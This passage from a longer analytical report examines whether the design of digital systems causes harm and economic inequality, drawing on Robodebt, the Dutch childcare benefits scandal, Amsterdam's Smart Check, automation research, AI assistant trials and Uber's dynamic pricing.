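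Suppose a casual worker at a beach café earns $2,000 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights of the busy season and nothing for the other 13, when she claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit stays at $600 if she earns up to $100 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. But her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

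| Invented example, per fortnight | Busy season | Rest of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $150 | $150 |
| False overpayment | none | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to $5,850. The scheme could automatically add a 10 percent penalty, which brings her bill to $6,435.

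A colleague who earned $1,000 every fortnight and received $150 would get no bill, because averaging is accurate for steady earnings. The errors affected people with irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

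The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, and the government later added more years. A pilot had already suggested that 60 percent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Averaging did not comply with the social security law on how to calculate income. But the Commission blamed people and institutions as well as the calculation. It described a powerful drive for savings and a cabinet submission that did not explicitly mention averaging. Officials concealed legal advice from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government,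 and none of the watchdogs stopped the scheme. The Commission's 57 recommendations address both the technology and the institutions. For example, it recommended that agencies publish their algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and that proposals to cabinet include the relevant legal advice.

The consequences of Robodebt are still unfolding. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one official intentionally misled another department in 2015, and a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court. In June 2026 a judge approved $475 million in further compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. This brought the scheme's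 cost to the government to more than $2.4 billion, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. In August the company that financed the lawsuit appealed over its own payout, according to Caulfield's (2026) *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. In September the government still expected victims to get their money before the end of the year, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes its plan to exempt the payments from tax and income tests.

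Changing the software, the legal checks or the agency's conduct could each have prevented most of the harm. If the program had treated an averaged figure only as a reason to ask the employer for payslips, the café worker would not have received a bill. If ministers had insisted on sound legal advice, they would have had to drop averaging or change the law. If managers had acted on the pilot, they would have stopped the scheme before its launch. Because these changes overlap in the harm they would have prevented, no fixed share of the blame belongs to the design, just as when the reminder and the appeals office prevent the same mistakes.

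Robodebt's calculation would have been just as unfair, however, if it had been legal. If Parliament had passed a law that allowed averaging, the café worker would have lawfully owed $6,435 for support she had needed. Blaming Robodebt on lawbreaking alone is therefore a mistake.

### What automation added to the policy

Someone who blames the policy can reply that the department had used averaging before, in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Staff working by hand could also have sent false bills. Managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and another program built to meet the same targets might have been just as harsh.

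But staff could not have sent nearly as many bills without automation. Before Robodebt, the department had reviewed about 20,000 of these files for each tax year. The original plan covered about 289,000 a year. Automation also sped up the recovery of money. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department automatically began to withhold part of their payments. Computers also generated the vast majority of the department's orders to seize former recipients' tax refunds and savings.

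The change in the burden of proof may have mattered most. Compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the recipient and, if necessary, demand information from employers before they decided whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with evidence from five years earlier that nobody had told her to keep. A department could shift the burden of proof with paper letters, so computers were not necessary for this. But the savings depended on removing staff, which left only the recipient to collect the evidence, and to that extent choosing the design also meant choosing the policy.

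Automation also weakened the protection that appeals usually give. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. A recipient could win her own appeal, but the program kept making the same calculation for everyone else.

The harsh policy explains why the department wanted the money, and the software helps explain how it could demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who owed nothing. This supports the claim that the software contributed to the harm. The arithmetic also supports the stronger claim that, wherever benefits depend on fortnightly income and people have irregular work, averaging will produce false debts unless someone checks them.

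### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the rules on repayment did more of the damage. The Dutch government helps parents pay for childcare. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The algorithm was only one part of the scandal, though critics often describe it as a scandal about an algorithm.

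Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. A civil servant then checked the high-scoring applications, with no information about why they had scored high. The model therefore influenced whom the tax authority investigated but did not determine what happened to them afterwards, a distinction BTW Media also stresses.

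One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this unlawful and discriminatory. It also condemned practices outside the model, including selecting people by nationality and storing their second nationalities. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority should have deleted the second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

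The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as others to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch* (2022). The question about citizenship may explain only part of this gap, since other inputs or officials' choices could have contributed.

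The repayment rules determined how much a mistake cost. For years the tax authority held that a parent who had not paid her full share of the childcare bill, or could not prove that she had, had no right to any benefit for that year. If she received €10,000 and paid only €900 of her €1,000 share, the authority would demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

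The authority made things worse by not telling parents for years what they had supposedly done wrong. According to Amnesty International, officials also had a perverse incentive to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true, because they had to prove that the new system was efficient.

Parliament's inquiries mostly blamed institutions. The first concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the second described a government "blind to people, blind to justice". The second inquiry also said that the government had acted illegally and that members of parliament and the press had created hype about fraud. These findings don't exonerate the software, because the regulator had already found part of it discriminatory.

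A hypothetical case can separate the harm of unequal suspicion from the harm of excessive bills. Suppose the authority checks 1,000 parents, of whom 600 have a foreign background, and sends one in ten of each group a €10,000 bill for a small mistake. If removing nationality from the model reduces the number with a foreign background to 450, but the authority still checks 1,000 parents, 100 of them still get the bill. If the authority instead bills parents in proportion to the mistake, each bill may fall to a few hundred euros, but 600 of the 1,000 parents under suspicion still have a foreign background.

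Changing the software would have reduced discrimination in who came under suspicion, and changing the repayment rule would have prevented most of the financial ruin, but neither change would have done both. If the agency had told parents what was missing and listened to their answers, it would have spared many who had done nothing wrong, but not a parent who had paid €100 too little, because the rule would still have made her repay the whole allowance.

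### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Officials in Amsterdam knew this history when they began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, in 2019. Caseworkers already made this choice by hand, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and unannounced home visits, and it may delay money that the applicant urgently needs. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and treat different groups fairly.

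The city took more care than most governments. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its method let people see how each item affected the score. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* explains that one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city also consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments persuaded officials to drop age and several other variables. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

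Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives detailed results on how the algorithm's first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The journalists got these results by having the city run their tests on its private data.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
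| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Both groups could complain about this model, because blameless non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than blameless Dutch applicants, while flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure made the disparity look smaller, since it put the risk about 30 percent higher for non-Dutch applicants, compared with about 70 percent higher when only blameless applicants were counted.

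More accurate predictions can narrow several such gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports' claim that narrowing one will always widen another is too strong. But if the groups really differ in how often they make errors, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all these measures at the same time.

The developers tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications with real problems, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. They did the reverse among applications without problems. In tests, this removed most of the gap by nationality. But it also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than others.

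In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias returned in the opposite direction.

| Group more likely to face a wrongful flag | Caseworkers | First version | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |

Some of this reversal may be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, which is 22 percent more. A model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. The city also couldn't compare the model with caseworkers over the same months, because the model had replaced them in the first screening. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether Smart Check was more biased than the caseworkers.

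The Smart Check pilot is better evidence that the model did not work as intended. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Part of the reason was probably its training data, in which more than half of the cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

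### Improve the model or give up the idea

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, and some of its faults looked repairable. Raising the score at which the model flagged an application would have led to fewer needless investigations. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

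These are good arguments against treating the old system as neutral. But they assume that the city had to choose between two ways of picking suspects. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that judging people by data on past behaviour was legitimate. He also warned that a model corrected for bias against migrants in general might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to find.

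A hypothetical example illustrates the Participation Council's objection about proportion. If 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud, a model that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others will flag 24 guilty people and 97 innocent ones. A better model would improve these figures, and Smart Check looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so more of its flags could be useful. But as long as fraud is rare, even an accurate model will subject many innocent people to intrusive investigations.

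Making investigations less harmful would help the people investigated, whether or not an algorithm selects them. The city has done this before without an algorithm, when it stopped visiting every applicant's home in 2007. It can't change everything alone because, according to a spokesperson, national law obliges municipalities to punish. A more lenient law would make a wrongful flag less dangerous, but it would not make the flags fairer between groups.

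The argument over fraud prediction continues in the Netherlands, where a commission called in May 2026 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, NL Times reported. Hans de Zwart would rather see the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would also make predictions from personal data, and it might overlook some groups more than others. But anyone it wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary letter about benefits rather than a home inspection.

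## Do digital systems widen economic inequality because of their design?

Robodebt made people poorer by miscalculating their incomes. A technology that works perfectly can also make people poorer by lowering the value of their work. For example, a welding robot that makes no mistakes may still eliminate welders' best-paid jobs. Evidence about pay and wealth mostly comes from economists, who usually compare groups of workers over many years and can rarely compare two designs of the same machine.

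### How automation can cut wages and raise output

Automation happens when machines or software take over tasks that people used to do. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) model an economy as a set of tasks, each done by whichever workers or machines can do it most cheaply. When a machine takes over a task, goods become cheaper to make, so output can rise. But the displaced workers then compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers their wages and may lower those of the people they compete with.

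Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract, a licence or the worker's bargaining position. Economists call the difference a rent. Firms have more reason to automate these jobs because they save the whole wage, including the rent.

Suppose a welder earns $27 an hour and her next-best job would pay $20, so $7 of her wage is a rent. She would also produce $20 worth of output an hour in that other job. A robot can do an hour of her current work for $15 in one case and $24 in another.

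| Invented figures, in dollars per hour of work | Robot costs $15 | Robot costs $24 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's saving | 12 | 3 |
| Welder's loss | 7 | 7 |
| Net gain to the economy | 5 | −4 |

The firm profits from either robot, and either makes the welder poorer. The cheap one makes the economy richer, but the expensive one makes it poorer because it uses $24 of resources to free an hour of labour worth only $20 elsewhere.

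Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. As Dizikes (2026) reports in MIT News, they divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender and ethnic background, and followed changes in 49 industries. They estimate that automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between these groups. The ordinary fall in demand for the affected workers makes up 42 percentage points of this, and the loss of rents makes up the other 10. Like the welder's job, the jobs these workers lost had paid more than their alternatives, by about 35 percent on average.

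The gains in output were small by comparison. Savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent over the 36 years, but Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that firms' preference for automating high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

The estimate covers only one kind of inequality. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wages became more equal, because workers between the 70th and 95th wage percentiles of each group lost the most. Some high-school graduates had found unusually good factory jobs, and when they lost those jobs, their pay moved closer to that of other graduates. The estimate also leaves out the division of income between workers and owners. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that workers' share of the value produced in American manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. They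 associate this fall with automation too. The fall widens the gap between households because a small part of the population owns most capital.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to design. The 52 percent figure depends on a model of how displaced workers compete with everyone else, and a different model might give a different figure. The rents come from contracts, licences and bargaining, which are part of the context rather than the design. Robohub reports that Acemoglu, discussing an earlier version of this research, said it did not completely rule out non-technological explanations and that workers' bargaining power often influences the pace of automation. Above all, the estimate compares the automation that took place with less automation, not with other machines that engineers might have built for the same factories.

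### Replacing the mechanic or extending her skill

Acemoglu thinks people could have built different machines. "It's all a choice, 100 percent," he told Dizikes. He and his colleagues illustrate the choice with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median salary in the United States is $79,000.

The first tool uses cameras and sensors on a worker's hard hat to give her exact instructions, so that even an untrained person can maintain an aeroplane. Airlines would then have no reason to pay for a certified mechanic's knowledge, and wages would fall even if airlines hired more people. The second recommends tests, fills in paperwork and helps a trained mechanic diagnose rarer faults. It makes her skill more useful, but it also lets beginners compete for work that only experienced mechanics used to do. The third trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone would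 be worse off, because few people do that job yet.

All three help keep aircraft or spacecraft working, but they would divide the gains very differently. They resemble the machine tools David Noble studied, which could either copy a machinist's work or bypass him.

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skill more valuable by extending what workers can do. They say only technologies that create new tasks do this unambiguously. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks do not always go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mainly removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

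In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans writes that he does not know what pro-worker AI is and doubts that anyone could learn it from the paper. He has a point, since the second tool helps some mechanics at the expense of others. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber are even harder to classify. They made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets much less valuable and pushed down drivers' earnings, but they also opened the job to millions of people. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call the apps pro-worker, though many of the new drivers might disagree. Asking which workers gain and which lose is more useful for judging inequality than giving a tool a single label.

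Acemoglu and colleagues also compare two real tools for low-paid workers. Empowerment Companion gives cleaners advice and step-by-step help and checks their finished work. Amazon Flex assigns work to delivery drivers, monitors them and can end their contracts. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is much the same and attribute the difference to intention. But intentions affect a driver only through what the app does, such as whether it reports her to a manager or lets her refuse a route. These are design choices, even if the underlying software is identical. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same workers. Acemoglu and colleagues also admit that employers might one day find Empowerment Companion more profitable as a means of surveillance.

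A Chinese delivery platform provides better evidence. Its couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building, and couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 developers gave the app a chatbot that converted speech to text and text to speech. The gap in reviews closed, and the couriers with hearing impairments began to outperform the others, as might be expected, since they worked longer hours and stayed longer on the platform. The buildings and customers had not changed, so much of the disadvantage had come from the app's design. Letting couriers text customers instead of calling might also have removed it.

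Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons why firms do not buy tools that extend workers' skills, even if those tools are very useful. Managers can profit from making well-paid workers replaceable even if production suffers, and some want to weaken a union, as McCormick did at his foundry. Software companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and many AI researchers see a machine that exceeds every human ability as the field's highest goal. The estimates about rents support the first reason, but the paper's evidence for the claim that most AI investment now favours automation is little more than anecdotal.

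Acemoglu and colleagues' practical argument is that AI works better as an assistant to workers than as a replacement for them, because a replacement must be nearly flawless while an assistant only has to be helpful. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. An assistant can also record how experts solve problems, and those records can be used to build a replacement. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves worry about firms that train AI on their employees' work, so a tool that benefits workers now may not continue to do so.

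### The same kind of AI, opposite results

Researchers have measured who benefits from AI assistants in several settings. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. The assistant read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. It had learned from past conversations, especially from what the most successful agents wrote.

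Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and did better work. Their gain was 34 percent in an earlier version of the paper. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

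A trial in Kenya had the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either a standard business guide or five months of access to an AI mentor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave advice over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no difference to business performance. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did just over 15 percent better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse.

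Suppose one owner made $200 a month before the trial and another made $100. If the percentages applied directly to their profits, they would now make $230 and $92, and the stronger business would earn 2.5 times as much as the weaker one, up from twice as much.

In the third case, the gap could grow even if everyone gains. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) describes a randomised trial in which teachers led pupils' use of the company's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind equates this to more than a year of typical progress. The pupils who were already strongest gained most.

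| Setting | What the AI did | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Suggested replies during a conversation | 15% more problems solved per hour | Less skilled agents |
| Kenyan businesses | Answered owners' questions | None | Owners already doing well |
| Schools in Sierra Leone | Taught mathematics in teacher-led sessions | 0.26 standard deviations | Stronger pupils |

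These studies differ in the tool, the task and the users, so they cannot show which of the three reversed the result. The task is one plausible cause. Customers of the same software tend to have similar problems, and the company had records of what had worked, whereas a struggling shopkeeper's problem may have no good solution. When Otis and colleagues first looked through the WhatsApp messages, they found that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems.

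The tools also required different skills. Suggestions appeared on a support agent's screen without her having to think of a question, and she could recognise a good one from her own conversation. A Kenyan owner had to decide what to ask and then judge whether the advice suited her business. If she was already bad at judging business ideas, the mentor's suggestions gave her more chances to choose badly. A mentor that first asked for her accounts, or suggested only cheap and reversible experiments, might have had a different effect. Testing both designs on similar owners would separate the effect of the design from that of the task, which the existing trials cannot do.

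Even so, the Kenyan trial is a broad comparison of designs. Similar people in the same economy received either a guide or a chatbot, and the chatbot widened the gap. This is good evidence that design contributes to inequality, although it does not show which feature of the chatbot was responsible.

The customer-support study is less direct evidence about economic inequality because it measured agents' work rather than their pay. If agents perform more equally, an employer might pay new agents more, stop paying a premium for experience, or hire fewer agents. The assistant had also learned from the best agents and made their knowledge available to everyone. If the company paid those agents nothing extra for it, the gap between agents might narrow while the company kept most of the gain.

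### Whether AI is closing the door on young workers

Those agents already had jobs. If an assistant lets one beginner do the work of two, some beginners may never be hired, and a study of people at work would miss them.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work.

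The cause is in dispute. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, months after American interest rates began to rise steeply and after technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effects of anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally. But a firm short of money may cut junior programmers first even without AI.

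Other data show less change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI. But they found that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14 percent less often than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. They found no such fall among older workers.

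These results can both be true if firms have hired fewer beginners and mostly avoided dismissing people. A graduate who can't find a first job in their field may stay in education or take other work, and so never appear in the unemployment figures. Firms might also behave differently in Denmark, where the economy and labour market differ from America's.

Even if AI is responsible, the cause may not be its design. The distinction between occupations where AI replaces work and those where it assists came from conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude. The same product therefore did both, depending on who used it and for what, which suggests that employers and users are part of the cause. Design may also contribute, because a developer can decide whether a coding tool hands over finished software or explains each step to a junior programmer.

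AI might also reduce wage inequality by competing with well-paid professionals. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) finds that high-wage jobs are more exposed to AI, which fits the economist David Autor's hypothesis that AI could reverse the recent polarisation of wages. But exposure is only a forecast of which tasks AI can do, not of whether a lawyer will lose income to AI or use it to take work from her junior colleagues.

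### Uber changes its pricing

In ride-hailing, one company writes the rules that set both the customer's price and the worker's pay. Uber's British fares used to depend on the distance and duration of a trip, and the company kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of Britain by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the time, the place, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors Uber has not disclosed.

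Under the old rule, Uber could not earn more from a trip unless the driver also earned more. Dynamic pricing removed this link.

| Invented trips | Uber's share at a fixed 25% | Uber's share when it varies |
|---|---|---|
| £10 fare | £2.50 | £0.50 (5%) |
| £20 fare | £5.00 | £5.00 (25%) |
| £30 fare | £7.50 | £13.50 (45%) |
| Total | £15.00 | £19.00 |

The average percentage is 25 in both columns, but Uber keeps £4 more, leaving the driver £41 instead of £45, because it takes a larger share of the fare on expensive trips.

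In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in records of more than 1.5 million Uber trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. Through it, 258 British drivers used their data protection rights to get the records from Uber.

After the change, Uber's average share was still 25 percent, but the median had risen to 29 percent. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be largest on the most expensive trips, where drivers earned less per minute than on cheaper ones. The money Uber kept for each hour of a driver's trips, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after the change, an increase of 38 percent. Binns and colleagues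 adjusted pay for inflation but do not say whether they adjusted this figure. British prices rose by roughly a fifth between the two periods, so the real increase may have been much smaller.

Uber drivers' pay depends on which hours count as work. An employment tribunal decided that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and ready to accept a trip, and the Supreme Court later upheld that decision. Uber, however, pays them only from the moment they accept a trip.

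| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation, before drivers' expenses | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting waiting time (the tribunal's definition) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Not counting waiting time (Uber's definition) | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Pay fell by 14 percent on the tribunal's definition but by only 3 percent on Uber's, so most of the loss came from longer waits between trips. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Dynamic pricing might have caused the longer waits, but drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently taken on many new drivers, which would have the same effect. More drivers mean quicker pick-ups for passengers and cost Uber very little, because it does not pay drivers while they wait.

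Of the 114 drivers with records covering both full years, 93 earned less per hour after dynamic pricing began and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues also show that these two groups had similar pay beforehand and then diverged. This is weaker evidence of growing inequality than it looks, because any set of drivers sorted by whether their pay rose or fell will split into two diverging groups. Comparing these drivers with drivers sorted the same way in an earlier year would show how much of the divergence was new.

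The evidence that pay became unpredictable is also mixed. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, where a perfect score was 1. A model trained on 2022 failed completely on 2023, which suggests that drivers' knowledge of what a trip would pay was suddenly useless. But a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, and one trained on 2019, long before dynamic pricing, still scored 0.83.

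Uber had already denied that it was taking more. After press reports that its share could reach 47 percent, a spokesman said that this was not the case when averaged over a week and that its share had "remained stable for many years". The average percentage in the study supports his claim of stability. But as the invented trips show, drivers' share of the money can change even when the average percentage is stable. Uber also calculates its share differently, by first subtracting passenger discounts and charges that it passes on to others. Around the end of 2024, it began to show drivers a weekly average in the app, but it still did not show its share of each trip.

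Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting times, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. Their participants were a tiny fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, goes further and describes dynamic pay as a system that continually tests what rates workers will accept. Uber's chief executive gave this view some support in early 2024, when he told investors that the company was targeting different trips to different drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. But the trip records do not show that the software offers drivers less because they accepted low pay before.

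The case that design affects how Uber and its drivers split the fare is much stronger than the case that it affects drivers' hourly pay. Under a fixed percentage commission, Uber could not take 5 percent of one fare and 45 percent of another, whatever happened to traffic or demand. Uber could restore the old link between fares and drivers' pay by changing one rule, but that would not guarantee higher hourly pay, because Uber might then lower its fares or admit even more drivers.

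### Why the designs lean one way

Uber's rule favoured the party that wrote it. Some scholars in STS argue that this is typical, and that the economic system shapes technologies before any user sees them. Birch's conference paper *Do artefacts have political economy?* (2024) adapts Winner's question to ask whether objects can lock people into a particular economic order. The full article, *Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?* (2025), appeared in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*.

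Birch makes a strong claim about some technologies and a weak one about others. Birch thinks advertising technology, the software that tracks people online and sells their attention, has an inherent political economy, while AI is only compatible with a particular economic order. This division is sensible because advertising software would have little use in an economy where nobody bought or sold attention, but a language model would still be the same technology if a hospital, a cooperative or a government used it. However, the strong claim may be true partly by definition, as with the one-way mirror, and it concerns an economic order rather than who ends up worse off.

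Shestakofsky and Petre (2024), in *Structures of Capital and Sociotechnical Change*, use fieldwork at two start-ups that depended on venture capital to show how financial pressure affects product design. Venture capital investors buy shares in young companies, expecting most to fail and relying on a few to multiply in value, so they prefer products that might grow enormously to ones that would make a modest profit.

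The first company, which the researchers call AllDone, connected customers with local cleaners, photographers and music teachers. An engineer wanted to give these sellers more control over their profiles, hoping that satisfied sellers would recommend the site. The director of engineering rejected the idea because the company was losing money and needed "a storyline that's compelling from an investment perspective". He thought search engines would bring in customers faster.

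The second company, Chartbeat, sold software that showed newspapers how many people were reading each article. Some newspapers wanted advice on how to use the figures. An employee explained that investors value consulting less than software, because a consultancy can only bill for each hour of work. Chartbeat put its effort into features that would keep journalists watching, including a dial designed to look broken when traffic was exceptionally high.

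These episodes are good evidence that investors influence which features a company builds, even when no investor is present. They are weaker evidence about inequality, which neither study measured. Nobody knows whether better profiles would have raised the sellers' incomes, and a company without investors might have rejected the same idea because it needed quick revenue. Studies of similar products from cooperatives, public bodies and ordinary firms would show whether the source of funding consistently affects who gains.

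The technology scholar danah boyd, who published a paper on the political economy of AI with Janet Vertesi, Alex Taylor and Ben Shestakofsky, makes a broader claim. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) writes that the people who fund and develop AI work through networks of power and wealth and try to sustain them. If so, companies will keep producing designs that favour owners, and correcting one product at a time will be slow. The design would still matter, because even if investors' demands explain why Uber wants a larger share of expensive fares, Uber takes that share through its pricing software.

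### From a product to a whole technology

The mixed results count heavily against the claim that AI as a whole is inherently unequal. One assistant helped the weakest support agents most, so AI does not always widen the gap between skilled and unskilled people. The delivery app for couriers with hearing impairments even turned their disadvantage into an advantage. The claim could be accurate only if "inequality" meant the gap between the companies that own AI and everyone else, which these studies did not measure.

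The mixed results do not excuse a particular product that widens inequality. The customer-support assistant does not help a Kenyan shopkeeper whose AI mentor lowered her profits. The claim that design contributes to inequality is well supported for individual products. The evidence is strongest where researchers changed only the tool, as in Kenya, or where the effect follows from a rule, as with Uber's split of the fare.

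The robust claim needs similar results across different settings, and so far there are few. Researchers would have to give the same AI mentor to business owners in several countries, or study the same pricing rule in cities with too many drivers and cities with too few. The evidence on automation comes closest, since automation has affected wages for decades and in many industries. But that evidence comes from one country, where unions were losing members and most new work went to graduates. Displaced workers, like the tomato pickers, may fare better where other jobs are easier to find.

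## How do current ethical evaluations leave inequality out?

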